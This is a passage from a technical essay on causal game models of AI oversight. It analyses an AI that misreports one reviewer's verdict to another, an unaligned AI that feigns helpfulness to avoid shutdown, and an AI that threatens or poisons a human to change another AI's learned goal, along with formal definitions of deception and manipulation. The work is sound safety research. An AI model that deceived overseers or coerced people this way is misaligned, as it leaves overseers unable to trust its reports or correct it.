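| gets a degree half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | hires all graduates and 80% of others | 4 |
| always gets a degree | hires all graduates and at most 60% of others | 3.5 |

Suppose the first equilibrium holds, and the hiring system would reject any graduate. This doesn't lower the firm's expected utility, because no graduates apply. If somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, his expected utility falls from 5 to −1.5, since he pays for a degree and gets no job. If the firm had known beforehand that every worker would have a degree, its system would have hired them all, and the worker's expected utility would have been 3.5.

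In the relay example, suppose engineers make the AI report approval every time. Reviewer 2 ignores the reports if he knows about this, and otherwise reads them as he always has. A company that ran this experiment without telling him would learn how much effect one unexpected false report can have, but not whether a policy of lying would work for long.

Sometimes only one side can adapt. A reviewer might grow suspicious within weeks, while the AI keeps the same policy until its next training run. To represent this, a modeller can set the AI's decision rule by intervention and let only reviewer 2's rule respond. The hiring example includes a similar case, where a lottery sends half the workers to university. A degree is then uninformative about the worker, so the hiring system hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25.

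Adaptation can also reverse the effect of a well-meant rule. British home insurers used to charge new customers less than renewing ones, and the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed banning this. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* models the ban with two insurers and market data from 2013 to 2018. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244. Afterward, one insurer charges everyone £288 and the other charges everyone £250, because both do better by exploiting customers who never switch than by competing for those who do. Customers are worse off on average, although the regulator had expected the opposite. They benefit from the ban only if the model also removes the £38 cost of switching. The model is highly simplified, but it shows why a company should not assume that reviewers and AI systems will behave as before once it changes the rules of oversight.

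### Earlier games with one overseer

Researchers had already modelled oversight by one person as a game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot work on a task together and share a reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. An appendix to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* represents this as a causal game with three time steps. At each step, both players observe the current state and act, and their actions lead to a new state and a reward that only the human observes.

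The appendix then analyzes the robot's incentives. The incentive criteria cover only one decision, so the analysis starts after both players have made their first move and the human has made her second, leaving only the robot's second action. The diagram admits a response incentive on the human's preferences, because they affect her action, which the robot observes. It also admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. Designers would want both incentives, since the robot is meant to learn what the human wants and act on it.

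This simplification leaves out the robot's first action, which affects the state in which the human makes her second move and so gives the robot a way to influence its overseer. Such influence is less worrying in CIRL, where the robot gains only when the human does, than in the relay example, where the AI gains from any release, good or bad.

In a second line of work, a human can override the AI's actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) modelled this as a decision problem in which the AI's choice affects the world only through a variable that a human may change. Kenton and colleagues redraw the problem as a mechanised graph, in which the human is a chance node and the AI's decision rule depends on how the override works. The AI may therefore adapt to a pattern of intervention even if it cannot see, when it chooses, whether the human will intervene.

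Shutdown games are a special case in which the AI acts, one human decides whether to order a shutdown, and the AI then obeys or disobeys. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses this setting to define shutdown instructability, which requires an AI to follow an overseer's shutdown instructions without inappropriately influencing them. With several overseers, the influence could be indirect. For example, an AI that obeyed every order might still falsely tell the person deciding on a shutdown that her colleague had seen no reason for concern.

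### More than one equilibrium

A game may have several equilibria, so a question about it may have different answers in different equilibria. The relay game always has an equilibrium in which reviewer 2 ignores the AI's reports. The AI then loses nothing by sending the same report every time, and he loses nothing by ignoring a report that never changes. With other payoffs, such as a costly audit for reports that conflict with his own evidence, the game may also have an equilibrium in which the AI is truthful.

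The AI's incentives differ between these equilibria. The AI may have an instrumental control incentive on the message if reviewer 2 pays attention to it, but not if he ignores it, because then changing the message cannot affect the AI's reward. A modeller therefore has to say whether an incentive exists in some equilibrium or in all of them. For a safety analysis, it is usually more cautious to count an incentive that exists in at least one equilibrium, since nobody can guarantee which equilibrium people and AI systems will settle into.

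Game theorists have stricter definitions of equilibrium, and Hammond and colleagues adapted two of them to MAIDs. Subgame perfection excludes equilibria that rely on threats a player would not carry out, and trembling-hand perfection requires each policy to remain a best response when the other players make small mistakes. Neither excludes the equilibrium in which reviewer 2 ignores the AI. If the AI occasionally sends a different report by accident, and the accidents are unrelated to reviewer 1's verdict, reviewer 2 still has no reason to pay attention.

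### What the players know and how well they reason

Causal games usually assume that every player knows the game's structure and all its probabilities, which amounts to a common prior. Reviewer 2 would have to know how accurate reviewer 1 is, how the AI earns its reward, and how often the ticketing system garbles a message. This is a demanding assumption for a model of oversight, because an AI may try to mislead reviewer 2 about these things. A modeller can treat reviewer 1's competence as uncertain, but all the players must start with the same probabilities for it. Incomplete-information games drop this requirement by giving each player separate beliefs about the game.

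Players do not have to be perfectly rational. In a mechanised game, each decision has a rationality relation, which specifies the decision rules the player might adopt given everyone else's rules and the functions of the game. A best-response relation allows only rules that maximise expected utility. A looser relation might allow any rule whose expected utility is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, which would suit a reviewer who stops looking for a better approach once his own works well enough. Another might describe a reviewer who trusts every report whatever the AI's policy is. His decision rule would never change, so no arrow would run to it from the AI's rule, and he would in effect be a chance node.

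Koller and Milch's test assumes that players choose best responses, so a different relation may need a different test. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives a general method for deriving one, starting from the probabilities on which the player's choice depends. Modellers cannot tell from the mathematics which relation describes real reviewers, and if they choose the wrong one, they may predict an equilibrium that never occurs.

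### Incentives with several adapting agents

The path criterion for instrumental control incentives applies to one agent making one decision. Kenton and colleagues show how it can fail when a system contains two agents. In a common reinforcement learning design, an actor chooses actions using a critic's predictions of the reward. A seemingly reasonable diagram treats only the critic as an agent, and the criterion then implies that the system has no incentive to influence its reward or the state of the world, although in practice it tries to influence both.

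The correct diagram has two agents, so the criterion does not apply to it. A less detailed diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent does show the expected incentives. Merging helps here because the actor and critic pursue reward together, but merging the two reviewers hid the incentive that mattered, because they are separate people whom the AI can influence separately.

Kenton and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a multi-agent concept of incentives was still missing, and that it should cover influence that several agents exert jointly. A year later, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* still listed the extension to several agents and several decisions as future work. One difficulty is that familiar results about single agents don't hold when there are several. For example, more information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, but it can hurt a player if the others know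 he has it. Definitions of manipulation between agents address the narrower problem of how to classify one agent's influence on another.

Until a general criterion exists, a modeller can find an equilibrium, fix reviewer 2's decision rule at its equilibrium value, and apply the path criterion to the AI's decision. The usual analysis then applies to the path D → M → J₂ → U. But this shows only what the AI could gain through reviewer 2 if his trust stays the same. To study a lasting change in the AI's policy, the modeller has to solve the game again.

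PyCID, an open-source Python library, can help with both steps. A user enters the arrows, assigns decision and utility nodes to agents, and supplies the probabilities. The library can compute Nash equilibria in MAIDs, but its incentive functions work only on single-agent diagrams. The user therefore has to hold reviewer 2's rule fixed before looking for the AI's incentives.

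## Definitions of manipulation between agents

In the relay game, the AI may gain by telling reviewer 2 that reviewer 1 approved software that reviewer 1 had rejected. Many people would call this manipulation, but it meets only some of the published definitions. Some definitions depend only on the graph, while others depend on which equilibrium the players reach and how well the target does in it. Nobody seems to have applied these definitions to an AI that misreports one overseer's decision to another, so the results for the relay game are new.

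### Four reasons to care about a decision

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what must be true of a MAID for an agent to care which action it takes, and identified four reasoning patterns. In direct effect, the agent changes its own utility without relying on anyone else's decision. In manipulation, it gets another agent to do something by affecting that agent's utility. In signalling, it chooses an action that conveys something the other agent wants to know. In revealing or denying, it controls whether the other agent learns something, which the first agent may not know itself.

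The main result is that an agent that cares about its decision always has at least one of the four patterns, assuming that agents never act differently because of information that makes no difference to them. Conversely, if a pattern is present, the agent cares about its decision under at least some choice of functions.

*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) gives an algorithm that looks for the paths each pattern requires. These are the paths for the AI's decision D in the relay game, where U is the AI's utility and U₂ is reviewer 2's.

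| Pattern | Paths required | Present in the relay game? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | D ⇢ U with no other decision on the way | No, the only path goes through J₂ |
| Manipulation | D ⇢ J₂ ⇢ U, and D ⇢ U₂ avoiding J₂ | No, every path from D to U₂ goes through J₂ |
| Signalling | D ⇢ J₂ ⇢ U, and something upstream of D with open paths to both U₂ and U | Yes |
| Revealing or denying | D ⇢ J₂ ⇢ U, and a path out of D that reaches U₂ through a collider reviewer 2 has observed | No, M has no parent except D |

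For signalling, the upstream variable is reviewer 1's judgment, J₁. The software's quality connects J₁ to both utilities, directly to U₂ and through what reviewer 2 notices to U.

Misreporting a colleague's view is therefore signalling in Pfeffer and Gal's sense, not manipulation. The pattern is the same whether the report is true or false. For manipulation, the AI would need some other way to influence reviewer 2. If it also scheduled his work, for example, it could commit to giving him extra reviews whenever he refused a release, which would add an arrow from D to U₂.

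Antos and Pfeffer also use "manipulation" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. They analyse a game in which an employer hires the same worker twice, and they count the employer's offer of higher pay as manipulation because it makes hard work more attractive. They also count a lazy worker's effort in the first round as manipulation if the worker is trying to look diligent and earn a better offer in the second.

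The signalling pattern disappears if reviewer 2 has no evidence of his own, because then the AI's reward no longer depends on the truth about reviewer 1. Antos and Pfeffer describe a card game with this structure. One player sees a card and tells another player whether it is high, medium or low. The second player wins $10 for guessing correctly. Whatever the card is, the first player gets $10 if the guess is high, $5 if it is medium and $2 if it is low. The first player therefore has no reason to tell the truth, so the second ignores him.

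That conclusion relies on the assumption about irrelevant information. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes an equilibrium of a similar game in which the first player always says "high" and the second always believes him. The second player loses nothing, because the three cards are equally likely and no guess is better than another. The first player gets $10 every time instead of a little over $5 on average. The algorithm discards such equilibria, although Antos and Pfeffer concede that people may not ignore irrelevant signals. For example, a reviewer might believe an uninformative report.

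Revealing or denying would apply if the AI only decided whether to forward reviewer 1's verdict, without reading it. The arrow J₁ → D would become J₁ → M, and the path would be D → M ← J₁ ← S₁ ← Q → U₂, where M is a collider that reviewer 2 observes. The AI could then influence reviewer 2 without lying or even knowing the verdict it was withholding.

*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) gives an example closer to an organisation with several reviewers. Members of an intelligence agency summarise information and pass it up to their superiors, but two members may be working to subvert the agency. Antos and Pfeffer treat members whose decisions have manipulation, signalling or revealing patterns as more likely suspects, and they also use the patterns to identify which variable may contain false information. Their method doesn't require solving the game or knowing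 the exact utilities. In the relay game, it would single out M.

### Two definitions of a manipulation incentive

Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a talk about AI systems that learn their goals from people, also defined manipulation by paths. An agent has a manipulation incentive over a target's decision if:

1. a path runs from the agent's decision through the target's decision to the agent's reward, and
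2. a path runs from the agent's decision to the target's reward.

Ward calls this definition equivalent to Pfeffer and Gal's manipulation pattern, and his diagram has an arrow directly from the agent's decision to the target's reward. But he doesn't explicitly require the path to the target's reward to avoid the target's decision. In the relay game, D → M → J₂ → U₂ therefore satisfies condition 2, so the AI would have a manipulation incentive over reviewer 2 even though Pfeffer and Gal's pattern is absent. On this reading, condition 2 adds almost nothing to condition 1, because nearly every player's decision affects that player's own utility. The two definitions are equivalent only if the path must avoid the target's decision.

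A later version depends on equilibrium behaviour instead. It uses the influence incentive, which Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define as follows. At a Nash equilibrium $\pi$, agent $i$ has an influence incentive on a variable $V$ if there is some policy $\hat{\pi}^i$ that is not a best response for agent $i$, such that

$$V(\pi) \neq V(\hat{\pi}^i, \pi_*^{-i}) \quad \text{for every best response } \pi_*^{-i} \text{ of the other players to } \hat{\pi}^i.$$

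In words, $V$ would have been different if the agent had played badly, no matter how the other players had adapted. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an influence incentive does not require the agent to gain anything through $V$, so side effects on $V$ also count.

In a forum post about their vaccine example, Ward and colleagues define a manipulation incentive as an influence incentive on a target's action that lowers the target's utility. If the target ends up better off, they call it a cooperation incentive.

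The result for the relay game depends on what reviewer 2 would do if the AI reported a rejection. Suppose the AI always reports approval, so he decides on his own evidence. In one equilibrium, he would refuse release if the AI reported a rejection. Honest reporting would then lead to fewer releases, so it is not a best response for the AI. Honest reporting would also change his decisions, because he would start to use the reports. The AI therefore has an influence incentive on J₂. In another equilibrium, he would ignore a reported rejection too. Every policy then gives the AI the same reward, so every policy is a best response and the AI has no influence incentive. The AI never reports a rejection in either equilibrium, so an observer would see identical behaviour.

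When the influence incentive exists, we still have to check whether reviewer 2 gets lower utility, and the definition does not specify what to compare his utility with. He does worse than he would if the AI reported honestly, but no worse than he would without any reports, because he knows the AI's policy and can ignore its reports. Comparing with honest reporting seems closer to what people mean by manipulation, but the modeller has to make that choice.

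The definition also requires a utility node for the target. If reviewer 2 is only a chance node, a modeller can compute how the AI affects his decision but not whether this harms him, because the diagram does not specify what is better or worse for him. The company's losses from faulty software cannot replace his utility, because the company is not the target.

If he has a utility of his own and the company pays him for each release, a false report of approval may earn him more money. The AI would then have a cooperation incentive under the definition, even though it deceived him and the company shipped bad software. A modeller could avoid this by giving him the utility he is supposed to have as a reviewer, but he may not act on that utility. Reviewer 1 is not a target under the definition because the AI does not influence any decision of hers, even though it misrepresents her and she may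 care about that.

### Deception without a model of beliefs

The 2022 workshop paper by Ward and colleagues defines deception by its effect on the target's behaviour, without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Their main example is a game between an AI and a human overseer who can shut it down. The AI is equally likely to be aligned ($V = 1$) or unaligned ($V = -1$), and only the AI knows which. It either helps humans ($D_S = 1$) or doesn't ($D_S = -1$). The overseer sees this and either leaves it running ($D_T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D_T = -1$). Their utilities are

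$$U_S = V D_S + 10 D_T, \qquad U_T = V D_T.$$

An unaligned AI prefers not to help, but it cares ten times as much about staying on. If the overseer shuts down any AI that doesn't help, an unaligned AI gets a utility of 9 by helping and −9 by not helping. In equilibrium, both types help and the overseer never shuts the AI down. Her expected utility is 0, since she is right half the time. It would be 1 if the AI helped only when aligned.

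The definition of deception has three steps.

1. The AI must have an influence incentive on the overseer's decision. It does, because if it helped only when aligned, she would shut it down half the time.
2. The influence must disappear, in every equilibrium, when the modeller adds an information link from V to the overseer's decision. It does, because an overseer who can see the AI's type shuts down exactly the unaligned ones, whatever they do. Steps 1 and 2 together define an incentive to signal V.
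3. With the AI's policy held fixed, the overseer must behave differently from how she would if she observed V. She does, since she would shut down the unaligned AI.

In the relay game, V is reviewer 1's judgment, J₁. In the equilibrium where the AI always reports approval and reviewer 2 would refuse release if he heard of a rejection, the AI has an influence incentive on reviewer 2's decision. This influence would disappear if he saw J₁ himself, because he would learn nothing more from the AI's report. If learning of a rejection would sometimes change his mind, the third condition also holds, and the AI has an incentive to deceive him about J₁. In the equilibrium where he ignores every report, the AI has no such incentive, because the first condition fails.

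Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent affects the target's utility only by influencing the target's decision, a truthful policy is best for the target. This condition holds for reviewer 2 as long as he cares only about the quality of his decisions, so he can't gain from being misled about J₁.

Besides lying, the definition covers deception that is only a side effect of what an AI is rewarded for. In one example from Ward and colleagues, an AI's only reward is for predicting a diamond's precise location in coordinates its human operator can't understand. By this definition, it has an incentive to deceive her, although it gains nothing from her ignorance. An AI whose developers rewarded it only for short reports might also leave out reviewer 1's doubts, and count as deceiving reviewer 2 even if it didn't care about releases. Ward and colleagues suggest that control incentives could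 separate intentional deception from these side effects.

In another example, an AI that wants to prevent nuclear launches can withhold an intelligence report it has not read. The human will launch a strike if she believes an attack is coming. If an attack is more likely than not, the AI reveals the report, which may change her mind. Otherwise it withholds the report, and under the definition, it then has an incentive to deceive her. Similarly, an AI that wanted releases would forward reviewer 1's verdict unread if reviewer 2 was otherwise going to refuse release, and withhold it if he was going to approve. Ward and colleagues note that a definition based on honesty, meaning that an agent accurately signals what it has observed, would not cover such cases.

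One of their theorems holds only for two players. A policy is truthful about V if the target acts as though she had observed V, whichever best responses the other players choose. With two players, an agent that has a signalling incentive has a deception incentive exactly when its policy is not truthful. This equivalence can fail with three players, because a policy may not be truthful even though nobody is deceived. Suppose the AI sends an accurate report to a team leader, who passes it on to reviewer 2 but would lose nothing by deleting it. Reviewer 2 learns the truth in this equilibrium, so the AI has no incentive to deceive him. But its policy is not truthful, because deleting the report would also be a best response for the team leader. When there are several overseers, a modeller should therefore test for deception directly rather than check whether the AI's policy is truthful.

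### The vaccine game

In the vaccine game, the AI on one team threatens to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human does as it wants. Each AI makes either 90 doses of one type of vaccine or 50 of each. In the published version by Ward and colleagues, the reward of team $j$ is

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of doses of each type and $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the team's human prefers type 1. Each human knows her own $\theta_j$, but the AIs do not.

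Making 90 doses of type 1 is worth $90\theta_j$, and making 50 of each type is always worth 50. An AI that knows nothing about its human's preference would expect $\theta_j$ to be about ½, so it would make 50 of each because 90 doses of one type would be worth 45. An AI whose human says she prefers type 1 would expect $\theta_j$ to be about ¾ if all values of $\theta_j$ were equally likely beforehand, which makes 90 doses of type 1 worth 67.5.

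To see what the threatening AI (the manipulator) gains by changing what the threatened human (the target) says, suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 for the manipulator's team and 0.2 for the target's, and that doses from both teams count towards both rewards. The manipulator makes 90 doses of type 1.

| The target human | Her AI makes | Manipulator's team gets | Target's team gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| states her real preference, with no threat | 90 of type 2 | 90 | 90 |
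| gives in and says nothing | 50 of each | 122 | 68 |
| gives in and claims to prefer type 1 | 90 of type 1 | 144 | 36 |
| defies the threat | nothing that survives | 0 | 0 |

The manipulator gains because the target's AI learns the wrong goal, or no goal. The target does best to give in, since even 36 is better than 0. The AI must be able to commit, because carrying out the threat would cost its own team everything as well. (With these values, each team would get 100 if both AIs made 50 of each type, but either AI could do better for its own team by switching to 90 of one.)

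The threat counts as manipulation under all the definitions above because it changes the target's statement, lowers her utility, and works through a path to her reward that doesn't depend on what she says. In the forum post, the manipulator instead poisons the target so that she gives no feedback. Poisoning her has a similar effect on her AI but doesn't rely on her weighing the consequences.

### The shared value prior

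To discourage such threats, Ward and colleagues propose the shared value prior, an assumption built into each AI that all the humans have similar preferences. Here it means that the two values of $\theta$ differ by less than some small $\epsilon$. Each AI can then learn about its own goal from the other team's human, so it has a reason to observe what she would have said rather than change it.

They state that $\epsilon \leq 1/18$ is small enough to make manipulation suboptimal in this game. Their published abstract doesn't derive the number, but it follows from the rewards. Making 90 doses of type 1 is better than making 50 of each only if $90\theta > 50$, so $\theta$ must be more than 5/9. By symmetry, making 90 of type 2 is better only if $\theta$ is less than 4/9. Now suppose the humans state different preferences, so one $\theta$ is above ½ and the other is below it. If they differ by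 less than 1/18, both must lie within 1/18 of ½, and

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{18} = \tfrac{4}{9}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{18} = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

Both AIs can therefore be certain that 50 of each is best. With a larger $\epsilon$, one of the humans might prefer one type so strongly that 90 doses of it would be better. The bound could be larger for an AI that only maximised its expected reward. If all permitted pairs of values were equally likely, each $\theta$ would on average lie $\epsilon/3$ from ½ when the humans disagreed, and the bound would be 1/6.

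The derivation suggests that the prior can remove the incentive to manipulate, as well as making observation valuable. If the humans are as similar as it assumes, both teams want the same thing whenever their humans name different types, so the manipulator gains nothing by changing what the other AI learns. The prior is harder to justify when preferences differ. With the values 0.8 and 0.2, an AI that wrongly assumed shared values would make 50 of each type. If the other AI still made 90 of type 2, the first team's reward would drop from 90 to 68. Ward and colleagues' argument that developers have selfish reasons to adopt the prior holds only where the prior is roughly true.

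They acknowledge other drawbacks. Influence may be worth more than information. Threats can be informative, since whether someone gives in reveals something about her preferences. An AI that values information might also interrogate people to extract as much of it as possible.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the post by Ward and colleagues, objecting that the solution is temporary at best, because once the AI has learned all it can about its reward, it no longer needs the other human to behave honestly and will start manipulating her. He was also wary of building in assumptions that might be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward accepted both points and said he was not sure he endorsed the prior. He suggested that the AI might stay uncertain for longer if the humans were themselves unsure what they wanted, or if their preferences changed over time. He still thought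 the right type of solution was an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation, and he had found it difficult to think of a more robust one.

Shah's objection seems right. In the relay game, the prior would not help even temporarily, because the AI can't learn anything about its reward from reviewer 2.

### When behaviour no longer reveals preferences

A theorem in the same post shows that manipulation can also prevent observers from learning what a target wants. Suppose a manipulator can make a target follow any policy, and let $m(T)$ be the policy that observers see target $T$ follow. If the manipulator doesn't care which targets follow which policies, so that $m(T)$ stays the same when $T$ changes, then observers can learn nothing about the target's reward function from her behaviour. This is because changing her reward function changes $T$, which does not change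 $m(T)$.

This conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the manipulator is indifferent. If some people are easier to push towards certain policies than others, then $m(T)$ depends on $T$, and an observer who knows how it depends can still learn something. Ward and colleagues add that manipulation need not occur, as long as the observer doesn't know whether it has. That seems too strong if it means that all the information is lost. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to favour or oppose a release, and there is a 10% chance that an AI has made her approve regardless. If she approves, the probability that she really favours the release is still 1/1.1, or about 91%.

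In the relay game, the AI can't dictate reviewer 2's decisions, because he has his own evidence. But if a company trained a model of his standards on his past decisions, it would have a milder version of the problem. Some of his approvals would reflect what the AI told him about reviewer 1, and the model would be trained as if they reflected his own judgment of the software.

### From two teams to one system

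The vaccine game is about rivalry between teams. In Ward's path notation, the manipulator's influence runs from its own decision, through the target human's statement and the target AI's decision, to its own reward. The relay game has only one AI. Reviewer 2's decision directly determines that AI's reward, and the AI influences him with information about a colleague rather than a threat. The vaccine game involves no second-order belief, since its target knows what she is being asked to do and need not hold a false belief about anyone.

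Giving both humans the same AI would not turn the vaccine game into the relay game either. An AI that learned its goal from both people's statements might threaten one of them to get a goal that was easier to satisfy, but that would be the older problem of a single agent tampering with its own reward, with two people to pressure instead of one. The vaccine game would also need one human to rely on the AI to find out what the other said, so that the AI could misreport it.

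## Worked example: misreporting one reviewer's judgment to another

We use invented numbers for the relay game to illustrate how much the AI gains by misreporting reviewer 1's judgment and how much reviewer 2 loses. The solution is new, but the proof adapts a standard argument from economics.

The software is equally likely to be good or bad. Reviewer 1's signal is right 80% of the time and reviewer 2's 70%, and their errors are independent. Reviewer 1 approves the software exactly when her signal is good. The AI sees her verdict but not the software's quality or reviewer 2's signal, and its message reaches reviewer 2 unaltered. Reviewer 2's utility is 1 for releasing good software, −1 for releasing bad software and 0 for refusing. The AI's utility is 1 for any release and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability of release.

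### If the AI tells the truth

Reviewer 2 has two pieces of evidence, his own signal and a truthful report of reviewer 1's verdict. By Bayes' rule, he can multiply the odds that each implies. Suppose she approves but his own signal is bad. The odds that the software is good are then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{12}{7},$$

which is a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. If the probability of good software is $p$, releasing it is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ to him, so he should release whenever $p$ is above ½.

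| Reviewer 1's verdict | Reviewer 2's signal | How often | Probability of good software | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | good | 31% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| approves | bad | 19% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| rejects | good | 19% | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| rejects | bad | 31% | 0.10 | −0.81 |

He therefore does best to follow reviewer 1 every time, even against his own signal. He then releases the 50% of all software that she approves. This consists of 40% of all software that is good and 10% that is bad, so his expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

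### If reviewer 2 believes a false report

If the AI instead reports approval every time, and reviewer 2 still takes its reports as truthful, he releases everything. The AI's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1. Reviewer 2's payoff falls to 0, because half of what he releases is bad. The entire loss comes from the half of the software that reviewer 1 rejected. Only 20% of that half is good, so releasing it lowers reviewer 2's payoff by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

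But he doesn't follow the AI's reports in any equilibrium of this game, as the proof below shows. A purely post-policy intervention would leave his equilibrium rule unchanged, so secretly switching the AI to constant approval would not increase releases.

The believed lie instead takes two interventions. In the first, a pre-policy intervention, developers make the AI truthful and tell reviewer 2, who adapts by following its reports. Someone then switches the AI to constant approval without telling him, which is a post-policy intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* notes that modellers can combine the two, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to players who each know about only some of the interventions. Here, reviewer 2 knows about only the first. Something similar could happen in practice if an AI reported honestly during a trial period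 and a later update changed its behaviour.

This lie would be easy to notice, because a truthful AI would report ten approvals in a row only about once in a thousand times.

### If reviewer 2 knows the AI's policy

If reviewer 2 knows that the AI always reports approval, he learns nothing from the report and does best to follow his own signal. He still releases half of the software, but makes more mistakes than he would with truthful reports.

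| | Probability of release | Good software released | Bad software released | Reviewer 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is truthful and he knows it | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| The AI always reports approval and he believes it | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The AI always reports approval and he knows it does | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The AI gains nothing from its policy once reviewer 2 has adapted, because it would get the same 0.5 by being truthful to someone who trusted it. Reviewer 2 is still 0.1 worse off than with truthful reports, because reviewer 1's information doesn't reach him, even though he has no false beliefs in this case.

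All of the loss comes from the 38% of cases in which the reviewers disagree. Across these cases, following reviewer 1 would add 0.05 to reviewer 2's expected payoff, while following his own signal subtracts 0.05. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material if removing it would lower the decision-maker's highest attainable expected utility. The AI's message is material to reviewer 2 if the AI is truthful, but not if it always reports approval.

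Nobody receives the missing 0.1, so both sides could agree to truthful reporting without the AI losing anything. But the AI might lose by becoming truthful on its own. Suppose reviewer 2 follows his own signal when he hears of an approval, and would refuse release if he heard of a rejection. If the AI started telling the truth and he hadn't yet noticed, he would release software only when reviewer 1 approved it and his own signal was good, so the probability of release would fall from 0.5 to 0.31.

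### Why every equilibrium has this outcome

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) states in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that if there are two actions and the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one, every equilibrium is uninformative. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would always send the one that led to the preferred action, whatever the truth was. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) and *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) give similar arguments for other games.

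The proof for the relay game needs an extra step because reviewer 2 has evidence of his own. An AI that knows reviewer 1 approved the software expects reviewer 2 to have a good signal 62% of the time, whereas an AI that knows she rejected it expects this only 38% of the time. The proof shows that the two AIs prefer the same message despite these different expectations.

1. Let $p$ be the probability of good software that reviewer 2 would infer from the message alone. If his own signal is good, he releases the software when $0.7p > 0.3(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.3$. If his signal is bad, he releases it when $0.3p > 0.7(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.7$. He therefore refuses every release if $p$ is below 0.3, follows his own signal if $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and releases everything if $p$ is above 0.7. At exactly 0.3 or 0.7, he may randomise between the neighbouring responses.

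2. The AI ranks these responses in the same order whatever reviewer 1 decided, as the probabilities of release show. Randomised responses fall in between.

| Reviewer 2's response | If reviewer 1 approved | If reviewer 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| refuses every release | 0 | 0 |
| follows his own signal | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| releases everything | 1 | 1 |

3. Suppose the AI sometimes sends each of two messages, and they lead to different responses. It would do better to send only the message with the better response, so this can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, all the messages that the AI ever sends must lead to the same response.

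4. Half of all software is good, so $p$ must average ½ over the messages the AI sends:

$$\sum_m P(m)\, p_m = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If reviewer 2 sometimes refused release despite a good signal, every $p_m$ would be at most 0.3. If he sometimes released software despite a bad signal, every $p_m$ would be at least 0.7. The $p_m$ average ½, so neither is possible, and he follows his own signal after every message the AI sends. The probability of release is 0.5 and his payoff is 0.2.

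In one such equilibrium, reviewer 2 ignores every report, but the AI's messages can still be informative. For example, the AI could report reviewer 1's verdict truthfully five times in six, at random. A reported approval would then make $p$ equal to 0.7, and a reported rejection would make it 0.3. Reviewer 2 would learn something from each report, but not enough to need to change his decision. As long as he followed his own signal, the AI would have no reason to be more or less truthful.

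### When the AI's reports could matter

The proof relies on reviewer 2 having only two actions. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied senders whose preferences, like the AI's, don't depend on the truth. They found that such a sender gains credibility by degrading self-serving information. For example, a sender can recommend her favourite option so often when it is wrong that the receiver only sometimes takes it. She then does no worse by recommending her second favourite when the evidence supports it. The AI has no second favourite, because the only alternative to its favourite, a release, is a refusal.

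When the receiver has his own evidence, the sender's preferences over messages can depend on the truth. In an example from *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023), the receiver can adopt either of two policies or neither, and the sender prefers one of them whatever the facts. The sender expects to gain more from recommending that policy when it is the right one, because the receiver's own evidence will then probably support it. Arieli and colleagues also show that when the receiver's evidence is very weak, messages can affect what he does only if he has at least three actions to choose from.

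An audit could be a third action for reviewer 2. Suppose a company rule requires one whenever the AI reports an approval and his own signal is bad. The audit blocks the release and gives the AI a penalty of $c$. If he otherwise follows the AI's reports, claiming approval is worth 0.62 − 0.38$c$ to the AI when reviewer 1 approved, and 0.38 − 0.62$c$ when she rejected. Reporting a rejection is worth 0. Truthful reporting is therefore best for the AI if $c$ is between about 0.61 and 1.63. With a smaller penalty, the AI would always claim approval, and with a larger one it would always report a rejection.

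Reports can also matter if reviewer 2 is choosing between products. In an example Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better, because she doesn't care which one the buyer takes. Her report raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI with two finished programs might truthfully report which one reviewer 1 preferred, but reviewer 2 would still learn nothing from its claims about whether reviewer 1 approved of either.

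Finally, the AI faces no penalty for lying in the basic game. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, even an arbitrarily small difference in the cost of messages can make them partly informative. But in the relay game, a penalty of less than 0.38 for each false report wouldn't improve reviewer 2's payoff. If the AI honestly reported rejections, reviewer 2 would refuse release each time. The AI could then do better by claiming approval, since he would have a good signal at least 38% of the time. Making the AI fully truthful would take a penalty of at least 1, because lying to a reviewer who follows its reports turns a certain refusal into a certain release.

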